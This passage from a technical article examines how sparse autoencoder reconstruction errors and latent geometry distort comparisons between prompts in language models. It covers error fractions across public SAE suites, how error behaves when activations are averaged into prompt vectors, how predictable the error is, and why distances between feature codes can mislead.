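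In these two models, ordinary tokens therefore differ little from each other along PC1, and the content FVU is the better estimate for almost any pair of them. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the offset explains variance equal to about 17 times the content variance, out of a total of about 20 times. The remainder could be a sampling difference or a real spread along PC1, so the estimate of about 30% is reliable for this model only when the two tokens in a pair have similar PC1 values.

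### Figures for publicly released SAEs

Most people who compare prompts will use an SAE that someone else has released, and the newer suites cover many recent models. Gemma Scope 2, from McDougall and colleagues, has SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, and its SAEs have 32,000 to 128,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active.

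Delisle and Tan tested a sample of sparse autoencoders from several suites on Wikipedia text. The ranges below cover different layers, widths and levels of sparsity, so they are not a ranking of the suites.

| Suite | Model tested | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 12–29% | 13–39% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 5–26% | 11–36% |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32–42% | 32–44% |
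| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | GPT-2 | 15–18% | 15–18% |
| Qwen-Scope, extreme activations removed | Qwen3-8B | 21–33% | 21–34% |

The gap between the two columns is much smaller than for the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, mainly because of differences in measurement. For the Gemma and Llama suites, Delisle and Tan left out the markers at the start and end of texts. For OpenAI's SAEs, they measured the FVU after rescaling every activation to the same length, which removes the influence of the massive tokens. Without this rescaling, the content FVU of an OpenAI SAE was 10.9 times its total FVU.

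Gemma Scope 2 is the main exception, with content FVUs typically about twice the total FVUs. Google's model card for one of the releases, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommends SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 latents, 30 to 60 of them active. Delisle and Tan tested SAEs with 64,000 latents on Gemma 3 1B. The total FVU was 5% and the content FVU 11% at layer 7, compared with 11% and 25% at layer 13, and 17% and 23% at layer 22. Layer 13 therefore looks clearly better than layer 22 by total FVU, although the layer 13 SAE leaves out slightly more of the content.

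Qwen-Scope requires more care because its developers removed activations of extreme length from the training data. When Delisle and Tan put these activations back into the test data, the total FVU at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B rose above 1, which is worse than always predicting the mean. The extreme activations made up about 0.8% of all activations, or roughly one per 128-token text, which suggests that they are mostly first tokens. If so, the SAEs work normally on the last token of a prompt but could badly distort an average that includes the first.

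### Training an SAE without the first principal component

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the mean and the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add both back to the reconstruction. They call this a PC1 bypass. It makes the error along PC1 nearly zero by construction and frees latents to represent the rest of the activation.

An ordinary SAE uses many latents to reconstruct PC1. On massive tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents had directions that overlapped noticeably with it. On ordinary tokens in Qwen-2.5-7B, about 27 did. Latents can reconstruct the same direction in many ways, so SAEs trained from different random starting points find different combinations. Of the 50 latents whose removal most harmed GPT-2's predictions, about 47 had no close match in another training run.

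With the bypass, the content FVU fell from 33.0% to 21.8% in Qwen-2.5-7B, a relative drop of 33.9%. The relative drop in the other eight models in the first table was 0.8–4.9%. The bypass carries one extra number per token, but this explains little of the gain in Qwen, because the SAE kept 99.4% of the improvement when it used one fewer active latent to compensate. Replacing Qwen's activations with reconstructions also harmed its predictions 44% less with the bypass. In the models where the most important latents had been hard to reproduce, 73–99.5% of the top 50 now had a match in another run.

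For comparing prompts, the bypass's effect on ordinary tokens matters more than its average effect across all tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, two thirds of the reduction in error came from the 1.9% of tokens with very large activations, while the squared error on ordinary tokens fell by 15%. On ordinary tokens in GPT-2 it fell by 2%, and in Pythia-1.4B by less than 1%. The bypass is worth using for a model like Qwen-2.5-7B, but in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B it barely changes the error's share of the variation between typical prompts.

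An alternative is whitening, which rescales the activations before training so that directions with little variance count for more. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that whitening lowered the content error by 39.4%, slightly more than the bypass did with the same number of coefficients (37.6%). But it raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value, so it suits comparisons that ignore PC1 better than comparisons of full activations.

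### From tokens to prompts

Even a content FVU measures differences between tokens, many of them within a single text. For example, a comma and a noun in the same sentence have very different activations. Averaging over tokens to make a prompt vector removes most of that variation and keeps what the prompt's tokens have in common. The SAE may reconstruct this shared part better or worse than the variation that averaging removes.

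To separate the two, split the variance of token activations into a between-prompt part and a within-prompt part. The first, Vb(x), is the variance of the prompts' own means, where each mean is what one would get from an unlimited number of tokens of that kind. The second, Vw(x), is the average variance of tokens around the mean of their prompt. The errors have corresponding parts, Vb(e) and Vw(e). If the mean error is zero, then

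token-level FVU = [Vb(e) + Vw(e)] / [Vb(x) + Vw(x)]

Averaging over n tokens leaves the between-prompt part unchanged and divides the within-prompt part by n, provided that the tokens' deviations from the prompt mean are independent. For unrelated prompts of equal length, the expected error share after pooling is

pooled share = [Vb(e) + Vw(e)/n] / [Vb(x) + Vw(x)/n]

In an invented example, the activations have a total variance of 100, with 10 between prompts and 90 within them. SAE 1 leaves an error variance of 28, of which 4 is between prompts. SAE 2 leaves an error variance of 22, of which 1 is between prompts. Their token-level FVUs are 28% and 22%, which most people would consider similar.

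With prompts of 100 tokens, the variance of the pooled activations is 10 + 0.9 = 10.9. The pooled errors have a variance of 4 + 0.24 = 4.24 for SAE 1 and 1 + 0.21 = 1.21 for SAE 2. The error shares are therefore 39% and 11%.

| Tokens averaged | SAE 1 | SAE 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 22% |
| 10 | 34% | 16% |
| 100 | 39% | 11% |
| No limit | 40% | 10% |

Pooling raises the error share for SAE 1 because its errors are more consistent within a prompt than the activations are, and lowers it for SAE 2 because its errors are less consistent. A tenth of the activations' variance is between prompts, compared with a seventh of SAE 1's error variance and less than a twentieth of SAE 2's. Similarly, the error share for paraphrases depended on whether the errors or the activations were more strongly correlated within a pair.

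The token-level FVU barely constrains the pooled share. With the same activations and an FVU of 22%, the pooled share could be anywhere from 2%, if all of the error variance were within prompts, to 93%, if the SAE missed everything that distinguishes one prompt's mean from another's. Real tokens are not independent, because neighbouring words influence each other, so pooling 100 tokens would reduce the within-prompt part by less than a factor of 100. The shares would then change more slowly from the first row of the table to the last.

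No one seems to have published these between-prompt variances for SAE errors, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work which found that whether SAEs learn features such as cities, animals and foods depends predictably on how often those features occur. A feature that stays active throughout a text occurs on many tokens, so SAEs should learn common topics early and leave little of them in the error. Delisle and Tan's classification experiments fit this prediction. Classifiers using 100 selected latents, averaged over each text's tokens, were only 1 to 4 percentage points less accurate than classifiers using the full averaged activations. But sentiment and broad news topics are easy to classify, and a classifier can succeed even when much of the distance between prompts is missing.

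The advantage of specialised SAEs suggests that averaging over tokens may raise the error's share of the variation between prompts on unusual subjects. If a general-purpose SAE has no latent for a narrow technical topic, it will probably make a similar error on many tokens of a prompt about that topic, and averaging would preserve this error. The error would still cancel between two prompts that share the topic, so it would distort distances most in a collection that covers many narrow topics. For everyday prompts that differ in common topics, averaging probably lowers the error's share.

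Massive activations cause a separate problem for averages, because the first token's weight depends on the length of the prompt. Delisle and Tan's figures for GPT-2 imply that a massive first token is roughly 3,000 units from ordinary tokens along PC1, while a typical ordinary token is only about 65 units from the mean in all other directions combined. Averaging reduces the 3,000 units to 150 in a 20-token prompt and to 60 in a 50-token prompt, so the two prompt vectors are 90 units apart because of length alone. An SAE that reconstructs PC1 accurately will reproduce this distance, which makes the error share misleadingly low. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids the problem in GPT-2, but not in models such as Qwen-2.5-7B that have massive activations elsewhere.

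Last-token vectors involve no averaging, but their error share can still be far from the FVU over all tokens if the prompts end with the same token. Suppose every prompt ends with a question mark, and token identity accounts for 40% of the variance among ordinary tokens. That 40% does not contribute to the distances between these prompts. If the SAE reconstructs it perfectly and the rest of the variance is unchanged, an FVU of 20% over all tokens becomes an error share of 0.20/0.60, or 33%.

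## Whether the error can be predicted from the input

The FVU is an average over many activations, so it doesn't show which prompts an SAE reconstructs worst or which differences between prompts it tends to lose. These can be known in advance only if the error isn't random noise, and Engels and colleagues found that it is far from random. A linear formula applied to the activation predicts most of the variation in the error's length and often about half of the error vector. Predicting the error from the features alone is much harder.

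They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Dropping the first 200 tokens of each passage left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on a random 150,000 of these and tested it on the other 97,000. They scored each regression by R², the fraction of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the target's mean. The random split probably put tokens from most passages in both sets, so R² on entirely new texts could be lower.

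### The length of the error

The simplest target is the squared length of the error, which is one number per token. The prediction has the form

‖e‖² ≈ a·x + a₀

where the regression chooses the vector a and the constant a₀. Across many combinations of model, layer, width and sparsity, Engels and colleagues report an R² of 70% to 95%, with the lowest values in the first and last few layers. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B it was between 86% and 95%. The length was harder to predict for wider and sparser SAEs.

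Simpler predictors of the error's length include the token's identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation, and the language model's loss on the token. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, all of these did significantly worse than the full activation in most layers, but token identity did better than the activation in the first few. Early layers mostly process each token separately, so the token largely determines how long the error is. In later layers the context matters too, so two prompts that end with the same question mark can have errors of very different lengths.

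A linear formula can predict the squared length of the error. Suppose that an SAE misses two features whose directions are at right angles to each other and to everything else in the activation. The first has the value 2 whenever it is present, and the second has the value 3. The squared length of the error is then 0, 4, 9 or 13, depending on which features are present. If a is 2 times the first direction plus 3 times the second, a·x equals the squared length in all four cases.

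The prediction is no longer exact if a feature's value varies, but it can still be good. For independent features whose values follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, R² is 82%. (Engels and colleagues give a correlation of 0.73 for this case, but their own formula yields 0.90, whose square is 82%.)

They infer that the errors consist mostly of sparse features that the SAE has not learned. The high R² fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. A linear formula could predict the error's length, whatever the error consists of, if the SAE reconstructs some kinds of text worse than others and the activation contains a direction for the kind of text.

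### The same tokens are hard for SAEs of different sizes

SAEs with 16,000 latents and SAEs with a million tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly. Engels and colleagues compared pairs of Gemma Scope SAEs of different sizes for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active latents. They predicted the larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's squared error by a single constant. R² was high for all pairs, although it was lower for pairs that differed more in size.

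A wider SAE will therefore shorten the errors but will probably leave the same prompts with the least reliable feature distances. Agreement between two SAEs is also weak evidence that a distance is right, since both may omit a lot from the same prompts. However, the experiment concerns only the lengths of the errors, and two SAEs can have equally long errors on a token that point in different directions.

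### The error vector and its linear part

Predicting the error vector requires a matrix B instead of a single vector. The regression finds the B and the constant vector b₀ that make the following prediction as accurate as possible:

e ≈ Bx + b₀

The prediction Bx + b₀ is the linear error, and the rest of e is the nonlinear error. Calling the rest "nonlinear" means only that this particular regression does not capture it.

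Engels and colleagues predicted the error vector from the input with an R² of 15% to 72%, and of 30% to 72% at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The R² fell as SAEs became wider and as they used more active latents, but more active latents made the error's length easier to predict.

The nonlinear FVU is the variance of the nonlinear error divided by the variance of the activations. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, it hardly changed with SAE width at a fixed number of active latents, but it was lower for SAEs with more active latents. With about 60 active latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, it stayed at around 12.2%. In other layers it fell somewhat as SAEs grew wider, but there were too few SAEs for those layers to be sure of this.

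The total FVU for the same layer falls towards a floor of 18.6% as width increases. The next table combines this curve with the constant nonlinear FVU. The last column is 1 − (nonlinear FVU / total FVU), which is the R² that the two fits imply if both FVUs are shares of total variance.

| Latents | Total FVU | Nonlinear FVU | Implied R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.2% | 61% |
| 131,072 | 25.1% | 12.2% | 51% |
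| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 12.2% | 44% |

These figures are approximate. Engels and colleagues describe the two parts of one SAE with 16,000 latents as roughly equal, which suggests an R² closer to 50%. Their R² values are also averages over the coordinates of the error. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such an average need not equal the share of the total error variance, because some coordinates vary more than others.

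If both trends continued, even an SAE of unlimited width would have some linear error, since the floor of 18.6% is above 12.2%.

### How much of this predictability is automatic

The activation x is the sum of the reconstruction r and the error e, so a regression from x to e should succeed to some extent whatever the error consists of. Its R² therefore needs a baseline.

We can find it by assuming that the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, which should be nearly true of a well-trained SAE. If the error were still correlated with some latent's value, changing that latent's decoder direction would lower the loss.

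Take one direction in activation space, along which the activations have variance λ. Suppose that the error contains a fraction f of this variance, called the missed fraction. The error's variance along the direction is fλ. Its covariance with the activation is also fλ, because the reconstruction contributes nothing to it. The best linear prediction multiplies the activation by the covariance divided by the activation's variance, which is f. The prediction therefore has variance f²λ, and

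R² = f²λ / fλ = f

If the SAE misses the same fraction of the variance in every direction, f equals the FVU, and so does R². For example, if that fraction is 25%, then 25% of the error's variance can be predicted from the input, even though the SAE misses no direction more than any other.

If the missed fraction varies between directions that can be treated separately, the overall R² is the average of the missed fractions, weighted by the error along each direction. This average is never lower than the FVU. The next table shows three invented SAEs with the same FVU.

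| What the SAE leaves out | FVU | R² |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the variance in every direction | 25% | 25% |
| Half the variance in some directions, which hold half of the total, and nothing elsewhere | 25% | 50% |
| All the variance in some directions, which hold a quarter of the total, and nothing elsewhere | 25% | 100% |

The finding that about half of the error is predictable is therefore less surprising. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the implied R² is about twice the FVU at all three widths, so roughly half of the R² is automatic. The rest is evidence that the SAE misses some directions much more than others.

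Engels and colleagues take the R² to mean that the SAE mostly fails to learn some large subspaces. An R² of 61% supports a milder claim, that the typical piece of error lies in a direction where the SAE misses about 61% of the variance. With a million latents, the figure is 44%, so the SAE reproduces more than half of the variance even in those directions. An R² of 15%, the lowest they report, could arise without any missed subspace if the SAE's FVU were also about 15%.

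The baseline also affects a comparison in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, which repeats these tests with SAEs trained on medical text. The medical SAEs had smaller errors than Gemma Scope, and the length and direction of those errors were less linearly predictable. The paper attributes this to the medical SAEs having learned linear structure that Gemma Scope leaves out. That may be right, but a lower FVU also lowers the automatic part of R², so some of the drop would occur even if the omissions of both kinds of SAE were spread over directions in the same way.

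Shrinkage doesn't explain the results either. Under pure shrinkage, the linear prediction would lie entirely along the activation. The cosine similarity between the two is about 0.5, so only about a quarter of the prediction's squared length lies in that direction.

But the cosine similarity doesn't prove that the SAE misses some content more than other content. Delisle and Tan found that the SAEs they trained reconstruct PC1 almost exactly. If an SAE also reproduced the mean activation, and these two components made up three quarters of the activation's squared length, missing the same fraction of every other component would produce a cosine similarity of 0.5.

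In that case R² would equal the content FVU, which is higher than the total FVU. PC1 would have to account for about half of the variance for this alone to explain the implied R² values. That seems unlikely for tokens after position 200, since the massive activations in Gemma 2 seem to occur mainly on the first token.

### What the two parts may consist of

To explain their results, Engels and colleagues divide the error into three components. Absent features are sparse features that the SAE has no latent for. The dense component is anything in the activation that is not a sparse sum of features, such as noise. Introduced error is what the SAE gets wrong about features it has learned, such as by giving a latent a slightly wrong direction or value.

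They suggest that linear error consists mostly of absent features and the dense component, while nonlinear error is mostly introduced by the SAE. If so, linear error would shrink as the SAE gets wider and learns more features, and nonlinear error would stay roughly constant. They observed both patterns, on average and on a sample of 100 individual tokens.

Using 329 SAEs, Engels and colleagues predicted the squared lengths of the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from the activation. The nonlinear error's length was notably harder to predict, which suggests that it contains fewer sparse features. They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. The new SAEs left 54% of the linear error's variance unexplained and 59% of the nonlinear error's.

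They also had a language model explain each new latent from examples, then use the explanation to predict where the latent would be active. These predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for latents trained on the linear error than for those trained on the nonlinear error. Knowing the length of the nonlinear error also slightly improved predictions of a larger SAE's errors, reducing the unexplained variance by up to 5%.

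All of these differences are in the same direction, but those between the new SAEs are small. The new SAEs left more than half of each part unexplained. If only one part consisted of learnable features, a new SAE should explain much more of that part than of the other.

The most direct test used artificial activations with known errors. Engels and colleagues treated reconstructions from an SAE, which are sums of known latents, as activations. They removed some latents to create absent features, added noise to the input to imitate the dense component, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimated dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimated introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise. Each estimate hardly varied with the other kind of noise.

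The method failed on a different kind of artificial data. Each activation was a sparse sum of vectors drawn from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, and leaving out some directions imitated an SAE that had not learned them. With no noise, there was no introduced error, so the nonlinear error should have been zero. Instead, it followed a parabola that peaked when an intermediate number of directions was missing.

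The R² baseline explains this shape. Random directions spread the omitted part almost evenly over the whole space, so the SAE misses roughly the same fraction f of the variance in every direction. The linear prediction then captures f² of the activations' variance and leaves f − f² = f(1 − f) unexplained. This parabola is zero when the SAE misses none or all of the variance and highest when it misses half. When the SAE lacks features that share directions with learned features, their absence alone therefore produces nonlinear error.

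Nonlinear error is therefore not a reliable measure of introduced error. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that if the missing features do not have a subspace of their own, it is only an upper bound. Some overlap is unavoidable because there are far more features than dimensions. The successful test shows that the method can work when the missing features are arranged like an SAE's own latents, but features that an SAE has never learned may be arranged differently.

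Even the constant nonlinear FVU does not require introduced error. Suppose that half of the variance lies in directions that the SAE reconstructs perfectly, and that it misses the same fraction f in all the others. The total FVU is then f/2 and the nonlinear FVU is f(1 − f)/2. Choosing f to match the total FVU at each of the three widths gives:

| Latents | Missed fraction f | Nonlinear FVU in this example | Fitted nonlinear FVU |
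|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 62% | 11.8% | 12.2% |
| 131,072 | 50% | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 44% | 12.3% | 12.2% |

R² equals f in this example, so it also nearly matches the implied values of 61%, 51% and 44%. Although the example is too simple to describe a real SAE, it shows that wider SAEs could be steadily learning more features, and introducing no error of their own, while the nonlinear error stays the same.

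### Which features an SAE may leave out

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows how an SAE could leave out some features while learning rarer ones. It treats training as a choice of how many latents to assign to each feature. A feature that is either present or absent needs only one latent, but a feature whose values lie on a circle can use dozens, because each additional latent covers a smaller arc more accurately.

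In one of their simulations, a single common feature of this kind took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only three million features. They do not know whether this happens in real models. When they let the toy feature vary in length as well as angle, adding latents stopped helping early on.

The size of a feature's values, as well as its frequency, affects whether an SAE learns it. A commenter on *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a LessWrong forum post, suggests that SAEs are unlikely to learn features that take up several dimensions but have small values. Such features use several latents and reduce the squared error very little. They could still be the main difference between two otherwise similar prompts.

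Another possibility is that some of the structure in activations is not sparse. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues hypothesise that activations contain a dense component that occupies only a few directions and is important to the model's computation. If SAEs reconstruct this component poorly, the missed fraction would be high along those directions, and the error would be mostly linear.

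The error also depends on the text the SAE was trained on. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that limit which features a fully trained SAE can leave in its error. It then tests whether an SAE trained on web text meets these conditions on other kinds of text. The clearest violations came from features for whitespace in computer code. An SAE trained on code would presumably represent these patterns better, so distances based on a web-text SAE may understate differences in how code is laid out.

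### Prediction from the features alone

All of the regressions so far start from the full activation. The code and the reconstruction contain much less information about the error. The decoder is already a linear map from the code to the activation, and training makes it as accurate as possible. If another linear map could predict part of the error from the code, adding it to the decoder would improve it. A linear prediction of a well-trained SAE's error from its code should therefore have an R² close to zero on text like its training data.

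Engels and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. For an SAE with 16,000 latents, a linear map of the reconstruction predicted 50% of the variance in the nonlinear error. They warn that the figure may mislead, because the definition of nonlinear error involves the reconstruction. Leaving out the constant, and writing I for the matrix that changes nothing, the nonlinear error is

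n = e − Bx = e − B(r + e) = (I − B)e − Br

The last term includes the reconstruction even if the reconstruction is unrelated to the error. In a direction with missed fraction f, the variance of n is f(1 − f)λ, and the last term contributes f²(1 − f)λ of it, a share of f. The definition alone would therefore produce a figure of 50% if most of the nonlinear error lay in directions where the SAE misses about half of the variance. The R² for the error vector suggests missed fractions of about this size, so the result probably contains little or no information about the actual error.

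Features from earlier parts of the model help slightly in predicting the error. In Gemma 2, the activation after a layer is the activation before it plus the outputs of the layer's attention and multilayer perceptron. Engels and colleagues used SAE reconstructions of these three quantities to predict the error at layer 20. They predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. At least in this layer, adding features from nearby parts of the model would therefore recover only a small part of what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

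A nonlinear function of the code might predict the error better than a linear one, but any function of the code must predict the same error for prompts that have the same code. In the worked example, prompts A and B have the same code, but their errors are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). A linear map of the activation can tell them apart because the activation still contains the third coordinate.

The length of the error could be easier to predict from the code than its direction. Prompts A and B have errors of the same length, and some latents may be active mainly on text that the SAE reconstructs badly. The number of active latents was a poor predictor in the comparison with simpler predictors, but which latents are active could be more informative.

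### How linear error changes distances

When one prompt's activation is subtracted from another's, the constant b₀ cancels. The difference between their errors is

Δe = BΔx + Δn

and the difference between their reconstructions is

Δr = (I − B)Δx − Δn

where Δn is the difference between their nonlinear errors. The matrix B is the same for every pair of prompts, so the linear error creates a consistent bias. Along a direction with missed fraction f, it removes the fraction f from every difference, large or small.

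For example, suppose two pairs of prompts each differ by 10 units, the first along a direction with a missed fraction of 80% and the second along a direction with a missed fraction of 10%. Ignoring the nonlinear error, the first pair's reconstructions are 2 units apart and the second pair's are 9 units apart, so the first pair looks far more similar. Rescaling all distances by the same factor cannot correct this. Using more prompts doesn't correct it either, because the error shrinks the distance for every pair that differs in this way.

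The average shortfall in squared distance understates the bias. For unrelated tokens, the average squared reconstruction distance is the sum of a linear and a nonlinear contribution. With the fits for 16,384 latents, the linear term (I − B)Δx gives 57% of the average squared raw distance and the nonlinear error adds 12%, for a total of 69%. The 31% shortfall matches the FVU, but the 12% comes from fluctuations in the nonlinear error and restores none of the differences that the linear error removed.

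The nonlinear part of Δe depends on both prompts, not just on the difference between them. In the earlier example of a latent with a threshold of 2.5, feature values of 2.6 and 2.4 became 2.6 and 0. If the values are 3.6 and 3.4, the SAE keeps both and reproduces the difference of 0.2. If they are 1.6 and 1.4, it drops both and the difference disappears. The original difference is 0.2 in all three cases, so a single matrix applied to it could not give these three different results.

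This matters most for related prompts. Suppose that the activations of two paraphrases have a correlation of 0.9 and differ along the same mix of directions as unrelated prompts. With the same fits, the linear error then accounts for 19% of their squared distance, as it does for unrelated prompts. The nonlinear error accounts for 12% if it also has a correlation of 0.9 between the paraphrases, but 61% if its correlation is only 0.5. These correlations are invented. Nonlinear error contributes less than linear error to the distance between unrelated prompts, but it could contribute more between paraphrases if rewording switches many latents on or off.

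### Which prompts' distances to trust least

Anyone who has both the activation and the SAE can calculate the error exactly, so they don't need to predict its length. If the errors of two unrelated prompts average zero, the expected squared distance between the errors is the sum of their squared lengths. Dividing this sum by the squared raw distance gives a rough error share for the pair.

Suppose two pairs of prompts each have a squared raw distance of 100. The errors in one pair have squared lengths of 5 and 10, and those in the other have squared lengths of 30 and 35. Adding the squared lengths gives expected error shares of 15% and 65%, even though the SAE and its FVU are the same for both pairs. This estimate is less useful for related prompts, because their errors may point in similar directions and largely cancel.

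The squared length of the error is close to a linear function of the activation, so prompts with nearby activations should tend to have errors of similar length. This suggests that unreliable distances occur in clusters. If the SAE reconstructs a prompt badly, it will usually reconstruct that prompt's neighbours badly too, so a search for the nearest neighbours compares distances that are all uncertain. The order of the neighbours in such a region can be mostly wrong even when the average error over a mixed collection of prompts is low.

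## Comparing prompts by their active features

Many people compare prompts by their codes because codes are easy to interpret. One can list the latents that two prompts share and read what each one stands for. A distance between codes omits the reconstruction errors, and it also adds distortions that would remain even if the SAE reconstructed every activation perfectly.

### The angles between latents

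Let Δz be the difference between two prompts' codes. The decoder is linear and its offset cancels, so Δr = DΔz. The squared reconstruction distance is therefore

‖Δr‖² = (DΔz)ᵀ(DΔz) = Δzᵀ(DᵀD)Δz

where ᵀ stands for the transpose. The matrix DᵀD has one row and one column for each latent. If every latent direction has length one, the entries on the diagonal are 1, and the entry for latents i and j is the cosine cᵢⱼ between their directions. Multiplying out gives

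‖Δr‖² = ‖Δz‖² + 2 Σ cᵢⱼ Δzᵢ Δzⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of different latents. The first term is the squared Euclidean code distance, and the sum is what the code distance leaves out.

Suppose two latents have unit-length decoder vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95. One prompt activates only the first latent and another activates only the second, both with a value of 1. The distance between their codes is √2, or about 1.41. The squared distance between their reconstructions is 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1, so the reconstructions are about 0.32 apart. If both reconstructions are perfect, the original activations are also 0.32 apart, and the code distance is about 4.5 times the activation distance despite there being no reconstruction error.

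A code distance is too large when one latent replaces a similar one, but it can also be too small, when similar latents rise together. If one prompt activates both latents with a value of 1 and the other activates neither, the code distance is again 1.41, but the reconstructions are 1.97 apart. If the angles were unrelated to which latents change together, the terms in the sum would tend to cancel, and the code distance would be about right on average.

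An SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so different codes can have identical reconstructions. In the small SAE from the worked example, the codes (0, 0.6, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0, 1) are 1.65 apart, but both decode to (0, 0, 0.8). The encoder may never produce both codes, but nothing in the decoder rules that out.

Correcting for the angles only requires multiplying Δz by D. This gives Δr, whose length is the reconstruction distance, and avoids computing the large matrix DᵀD.

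The offset b cancels in distances between reconstructions, but it affects their cosine similarity because every reconstruction includes it. The codes do not include b. Suppose two codes share no latents, their decoded parts each have length 5 and are at right angles to each other, and b has length 10 and is at right angles to both. The cosine similarity of the codes is 0, while that of the reconstructions is 100/125, or 0.8. Two prompts can therefore have codes with low similarity and activations with high similarity.

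Jaccard similarity ignores both activation values and the angles between latents. A latent that barely passes its threshold counts as much as the strongest one, and two nearly parallel latents count as entirely different. The score can also understate how many latents two prompts share. If both prompts have the same number of active latents and their Jaccard similarity is J, they share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of those latents, so a score of 0.5 means that two thirds of each prompt's active latents are also active for the other.

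### How nearby activations get different latents

An SAE is likely to have pairs of nearly parallel latents when it spreads many latents over one continuous feature, such as the circular features Michaud and colleagues studied. Suppose activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE covers it with 20 latents placed 18° apart and keeps only the largest score. Neighbouring latents have a cosine of 0.95, as in the calculation above. The FVU is only 0.8%, but distances between codes can be very different from distances between the activations.

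| Positions on the circle | Raw distance | Reconstruction distance | Code distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9° and 9.1° | 0.003 | 0.31 | 1.40 |
| −8.9° and 8.9° | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 18° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.41 |
| 0° and 90° | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0° and 180° | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

The first two activations are almost identical, but they fall on opposite sides of the boundary at 9° between two latents, so their code distance is about 400 times their raw distance. The last three rows show that once two prompts share no active latents, the code distance depends only on the sizes of their latent values, so it can't distinguish neighbours on the circle from opposite points.

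Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, prove a general condition under which some nearby activations have different sets of active latents, which they call support switching. They assume that activations lie on a smooth surface. Support switching occurs near a point on this surface if the reconstruction error is low and the number of active latents is no larger than the number of independent directions in which an activation can move along the surface at that point.

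This happens because a fixed set of K latents can only reconstruct points in a flat region with K dimensions. If the activation can move in more than K directions, the SAE has to switch between sets of latents to keep the error low. The circle is the borderline case, with one active latent and one direction of movement. A single latent can only reconstruct points along a straight line, and the circle soon curves away from that line.

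The result doesn't show how much the sets differ. If two sets of 60 active latents share 59, their Jaccard similarity is still 0.97. Support switching is a serious problem for comparisons only when many latents switch over a small distance.

Lubana and colleagues also give evidence that the problem grows with the length of the text. In two language models, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations at each position, which is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary. This dimension rose steadily with position, but it was nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics don't change over time. They also approximated each token's activation as a weighted sum of the activations before it, which explained up to 80% of the variance with 500 tokens of context.

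Some of that 80% would be expected by chance. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and 500 arbitrary vectors in a space of that size would explain about 22% of a random vector. The rest shows that much of a token's activation repeats what earlier tokens contained.

Lubana and colleagues argue that SAEs are badly suited to such data because the training loss treats every token separately, which amounts to assuming that the number of active features has the same distribution at every position. This assumption strictly constrains TopK SAEs but not JumpReLU SAEs. If the argument is right, code distances between the last tokens of long prompts should be less reliable than those between the last tokens of short prompts, particularly for TopK SAEs. Engels and colleagues observed that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, which is consistent with this prediction, although their observation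 concerns the error rather than the codes.

### Codes and activations on the same text

Two SAEs with similar reconstruction errors can give very different distances between the codes for the same prompts. Lubana and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, along with a new method called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part it can predict from earlier tokens and a sparse "novel" part. On stories, web text and code, the best ordinary SAE and the new method both had normalised errors of 0.14 to 0.15.

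To compare the codes, they split the activations along each text into two parts with equal energy, a slow part that changes gradually from token to token and a fast part that changes abruptly. They then measured how closely the similarities between codes matched the similarities within each part, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Code | Match with slow part | Match with fast part |
|---|---|---|
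| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part of the new method | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part of the new method | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The codes of ordinary SAEs match the fast part better. Clustering these codes mostly grouped tokens by word, such as all occurrences of "and" in a story, whereas clusters of the predictable part followed the story's events. This suggests that when prompts are represented by their last token, code distances give the final word too much weight relative to the topic. Averaging codes over a prompt should reduce the effect, because the fast part varies from token to token and partly cancels.

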